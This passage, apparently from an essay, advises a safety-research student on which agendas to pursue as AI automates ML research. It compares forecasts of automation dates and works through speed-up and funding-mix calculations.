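| Tasks AI can lead now | Proposing changes, coding, small trials | Coding a proposed test, running it on models | Test software, simulated users, routine analysis |
| Tasks people still direct | Choosing what to try on a large model | Choosing a definition, deciding which counterexamples count | Choosing measurements, arranging access to workplaces |
| When AI could lead the rest | 2027 to 2029 | Late 2027 to 2033 | 2028 to 2033, though each test still takes months |
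| Who needs the result, and when | AI companies, now | Developers relying on automated interpretability, perhaps from late 2027 | Developers and customers of such agents, perhaps from 2028 |
| Does later automated research need it? | Very little | Yes, as a standard to meet | Yes, as records nobody can recreate |
| Who else will do it | Every leading company | A few research groups | Companies, probably in private |
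| Verdict | Drop | Do now | Redesign |
| Judgement that would reverse the verdict | Who else will do it | Whether later research needs it | Whether old records stay useful |

The student's difficulty with the efficiency agenda is that companies will keep making training more efficient while she works. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that human-led research makes each leading company's training about four times as efficient every year. If the student finds a way to save 20% of the computing power, the same budget goes 1.25 times as far. At the companies' usual pace, that equals 12 × ln(1.25)/ln(4) months of progress, or about 1.9 months. If AI makes their research 1.7 times as fast, it equals about 1.1 months, which is less time than a conference takes to review her paper.

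She should choose this agenda only if she can find a goal that companies neglect, such as getting a useful model to run on the old computers in a rural clinic, because then nobody else is likely to produce the result soon. If she finds one, she should have agents run most of the trials. An AI company would decide differently, because even a month's lead matters to it.

The student should start now on defining what makes an explanation correct, since automated searches for explanations depend on that definition. She should aim for a usable test within six months, then ask other people to find cases where it fails. Some evidence suggests she shouldn't count on being better than AI at choosing the experiments. In an August update, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, cited preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste. But those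 results covered tasks with verifiable answers, and there are no established answers for judging whether a counterexample refutes a definition of explanation.

The verdict holds only if somebody will use the definition. If developers decide whether to trust a model from its behaviour alone, without relying on explanations of its inner workings, the work is not urgent. The student can look into this in a week by asking a few safety teams which decision they would make differently if they had her test.

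In the agenda on agents that learn, the student should start with the slow part, collecting records from workplaces, and leave most of the rest for later. She would spend her first three months choosing measurements and persuading workplaces to take part, then start recording in April 2027. By the end of 2028 she would have 21 months of records. A group that waited until January 2028 for AI to plan the whole study would have at most 12 months, however good the plan was. She shouldn't build an elaborate simulation or analysis system herself, since later agents can probably build both faster.

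If she can't learn anything about later agents from records of 2027's agents, she should defer the study until the later agents exist. This could happen if companies move from agents that write notes to agents that change their weights. To check this early, she could give an older and a newer agent the same job and see whether they lose skills in similar ways.

### What forecasters mean by automation

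The dates are the least certain row in the table. Current forecasts differ by more than twenty years, partly because they refer to different events.

In the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026), all the forecasters expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only its automated researchers than only a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks such a system is somewhat less than 50% likely to arrive in 2027, but would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

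The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives much later dates, but for a different event, the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). It surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions). Its definition of AGI requires AI to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

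| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% likely before 2028 |
| Zvi, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AGI | Median of 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |
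| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI | Median of 2047, if it arrives before 2100 |

The institute's definition of AGI is closest to the AI Futures Project's second milestone, so the two groups do disagree. But a student can't treat 2050 as the date when AI will take over machine-learning research, because AI could do that and still be worse than a good lawyer or architect. The panel also answered in April and May, before METR's assessment of Anthropic. The Forecasting Research Institute had already concluded from recent benchmark results, in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

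A superhuman AI researcher wouldn't by itself make human researchers useless, because the definition compares AI alone with people who have no AI, and people working with AI might do better than both. But AI could take over an agenda with clear scores well before a superhuman AI researcher arrives. So neither group has forecast the date the student needs, which is when AI could lead the remaining tasks on her list.

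### Why the dates move so much

Lifland and colleagues got a date of July or September 2027 by extending the recent trend in AI's research taste, late 2027 by extending the automation levels that Anthropic published, and mid-2028 from employees' own reports of their productivity. The agreement among these estimates is less reassuring than it looks, because much of the evidence comes from one company and METR's report influenced the forecasters more than anything else.

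They read that report as implying that AI currently speeds up progress 1.7 times. A speed-up that large by November had a probability of less than 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model, published less than three months earlier. In one new calculation, they therefore kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, and got a median of February 2027. This correction is sensible if the estimate is right, but if the true speed-up is closer to 1.2, they discarded the most accurate futures.

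Anthropic's redactions make it hard for outsiders to tell which is the case. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), even Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is very worried by the report, thinks the debate urgently needs far more concrete evidence. Naam cites economists who found that increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

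A simpler calculation shows how much the date depends on quantities that are hard to measure. In August the AI Futures Project estimated when AI companies would rather fire their human programmers than give up AI for coding. Let *u* be the number of times faster that programmers work with AI. If *u* − 1 doubles every *d* months, then *u* will reach 20 after

*d* × log₂(19/(*u* − 1)) months.

Daniel Kokotajlo's central estimates of *u* = 2 and *d* = 5 give 21 months, or about May 2028. The table changes one estimate at a time.

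| Current speed-up (*u*) | Doubling time (*d*) | Months from August 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.6 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 33 | May 2029 |

The shorter doubling time comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff, and the lower speed-up is the top of the range in a METR study that METR thought was biased downwards. Choosing one rather than the other moves the date by a year and a half. Respondents to METR's survey of AI users expected slower growth than in any row of the table. They estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast a multiple of 2.5 for March 2027.

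### One agenda under two dates

Zvi advises against any plan that works only if the crucial events happen in 2027, or only if they don't. The agenda on explanations shows how a student might follow this advice. Suppose it consists of a usable test, which would take her 6 months, and a full theory of explanation, which would take her 30 months. The early date for automation is October 2027, 9 months after she starts, and the late date is January 2033, 72 months after she starts. After either date, AI does the remaining work ten times as fast as she would.

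| Order | Early date: test finished | Early date: theory finished | Late date: test finished | Late date: theory finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test first | Month 6 | Month 11.7 | Month 6 | Month 36 |
| Theory first | Month 11.7 | Month 11.1 | Month 36 | Month 30 |

If automation comes early, starting with the test delays the theory by less than three weeks and gives developers the test almost six months sooner, while they can still use it to decide how far to trust their first automated interpretability researchers. If automation comes late, starting with the test delays the theory by six months, but the student still finishes it three years before AI could have taken over the work. She should therefore start with the test whichever date she believes, and she doesn't need to decide which date is right until July 2027, when she will know more.

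The tenfold speed-up is a high estimate for theoretical work, because people may need a long time to decide whether an AI's theory is right. A smaller speed-up would make early work on the theory more valuable, but it would also increase the harm from having no test when automated research began.

### Mixing bets

A funder can't avoid the question of when automation will arrive as easily, because she has to commit money to several people at once. Suppose she can pay for four projects, choosing from quick ones that prepare tests and records for the models due in 2027 and slow ones that develop theory over three years. The slow projects will be mostly unfinished if automation comes early, and the quick ones will mostly cover models that nobody uses any more if it comes late.

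Suppose the first two projects of each kind, quick or slow, are worth 10 points each if automation comes when they assume it will and 2 if it doesn't. A third or fourth project of the same kind is worth half as much, because the first grants went to the best people and questions. Four quick projects are then worth 30 points if automation comes early and 6 if it comes late. Four slow projects are worth 6 points if it comes early and 30 if it comes late, and two of each are worth 24 in either case. The table shows the average value of each mix for three probabilities of early automation.

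| Chance that automation comes early | Four quick projects | Four slow projects | Two of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.4 | 27.6 | 24 |
| 40% | 15.6 | 20.4 | 24 |
| 65% | 21.6 | 14.4 | 24 |

The mixture has the highest average when the chance of early automation is between 25% and 75%. A funder who shares Zvi's view and one who thinks 2027 is likely could therefore disagree about the forecast and still make the same grants. A funder who gives early automation a 10% chance should put nearly everything into slow projects.

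Mixing raises the average here only because later projects of the same kind add less. If all four were worth as much as the first, four slow projects would average 27.2 points at a 40% chance of early automation, against 24 for the mixture. The mixture would then do better only if automation came early, when the four slow projects would be worth just 8 points. A funder who is one of many can reasonably take that risk if others are funding quick projects, and if all the others are, she should fund more slow ones.

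One student can't work on four projects at once, but she can choose an agenda whose parts suit different dates, as the test and the theory do.

### Common mistakes

People often assume that AI will always be bad at what it does badly today. Even specialists get this wrong. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A student whose plan depends on AI lacking research taste should write down the date by which she expects that to change, and check that the plan still works afterward.

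A problem can also be difficult without being valuable. Improving a training method by another 0.1% by hand is extremely difficult, but an agent may do it overnight, or nobody may want the improvement. It helps to ask who would act differently if they had the answer. If the student can't name anyone, the problem may still be worth studying out of curiosity, but its difficulty doesn't make it a safe career choice.

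To count as safety research for this procedure, a project should change a decision about whether or how to use a system. Researchers sometimes give a favourite topic that label because they have heard that safety research will stay valuable. For example, someone who works on cheaper training could argue that companies would use the savings to run more safety tests. But Anthropic has said that about 6% of its research computing goes to safety, so if it divided the savings the same way, about 94% would go to other work.

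People also forget that switching agendas takes time. If a student needs 6 months to read and learn new tools, and she has 36 months left, the new agenda has to be at least 1.2 times as valuable per month as the old one to justify the switch (36/30). With 12 months left, it has to be at least twice as valuable (12/6). A student who suspects she has chosen badly should therefore switch early or redesign her current agenda.

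She shouldn't change topic every time the forecasts change. The forecasting company FutureSearch found that most of the forecasters it followed moved their AGI dates later between 2025 and 2026, but that all who changed their dates between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 after three months. A student who changed topic after each of these shifts would have spent most of a year learning new tools.

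### When to assess the agenda again

It is better to decide in advance which observations would matter, because this makes inconvenient evidence harder to explain away. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, for example, the author considered it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was as useful as having every employee work four times as fast, in meetings as well as in coding, but said he would radically shorten his forecasts if he came to believe it.

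For the three agendas, the student's list might look like this.

| Observation | What to reconsider |
|---|---|
| A new agent completes most of the tasks she still directs, in several attempts, without her help | Every automation level, and whether to hand those tasks over |
| Experts who don't know the source prefer an AI's judgements about her counterexamples to hers | Whether to defer the rest of the work on explanations |
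| A safety team says that it wouldn't use her test | Whether anyone needs the result |
| Another group publishes a similar definition or a large set of agent records | Whether to build on their work and drop her own version |
| Companies start selling agents that change their weights | Which measurements to keep in the study of learning agents |
| Companies or governments agree to slow AI development | The early dates, since the AI Futures forecasts assume no such slowdown |

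In a statement that ETV Bharat published, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. He promised a report within weeks on the company's own analysis of its speed. The Indian Express quotes METR as seeing some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role. If Anthropic reports that they already do, the student should bring forward the early date for all three agendas, especially efficiency.

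One warning sign may have appeared already. The Random Archivist's *2027*, a post on a personal blog, reports that OpenAI's November safety documentation rates a new Astra model as "High" in its ability to improve AI. Before acting on this, the student should check OpenAI's document to see which tasks the rating covers. If the rating is based on tuning and debugging training code, the case for dropping the efficiency agenda gets stronger and the other two verdicts barely change. If the model also chose research questions that experts judged worth pursuing, she should repeat all seven steps.
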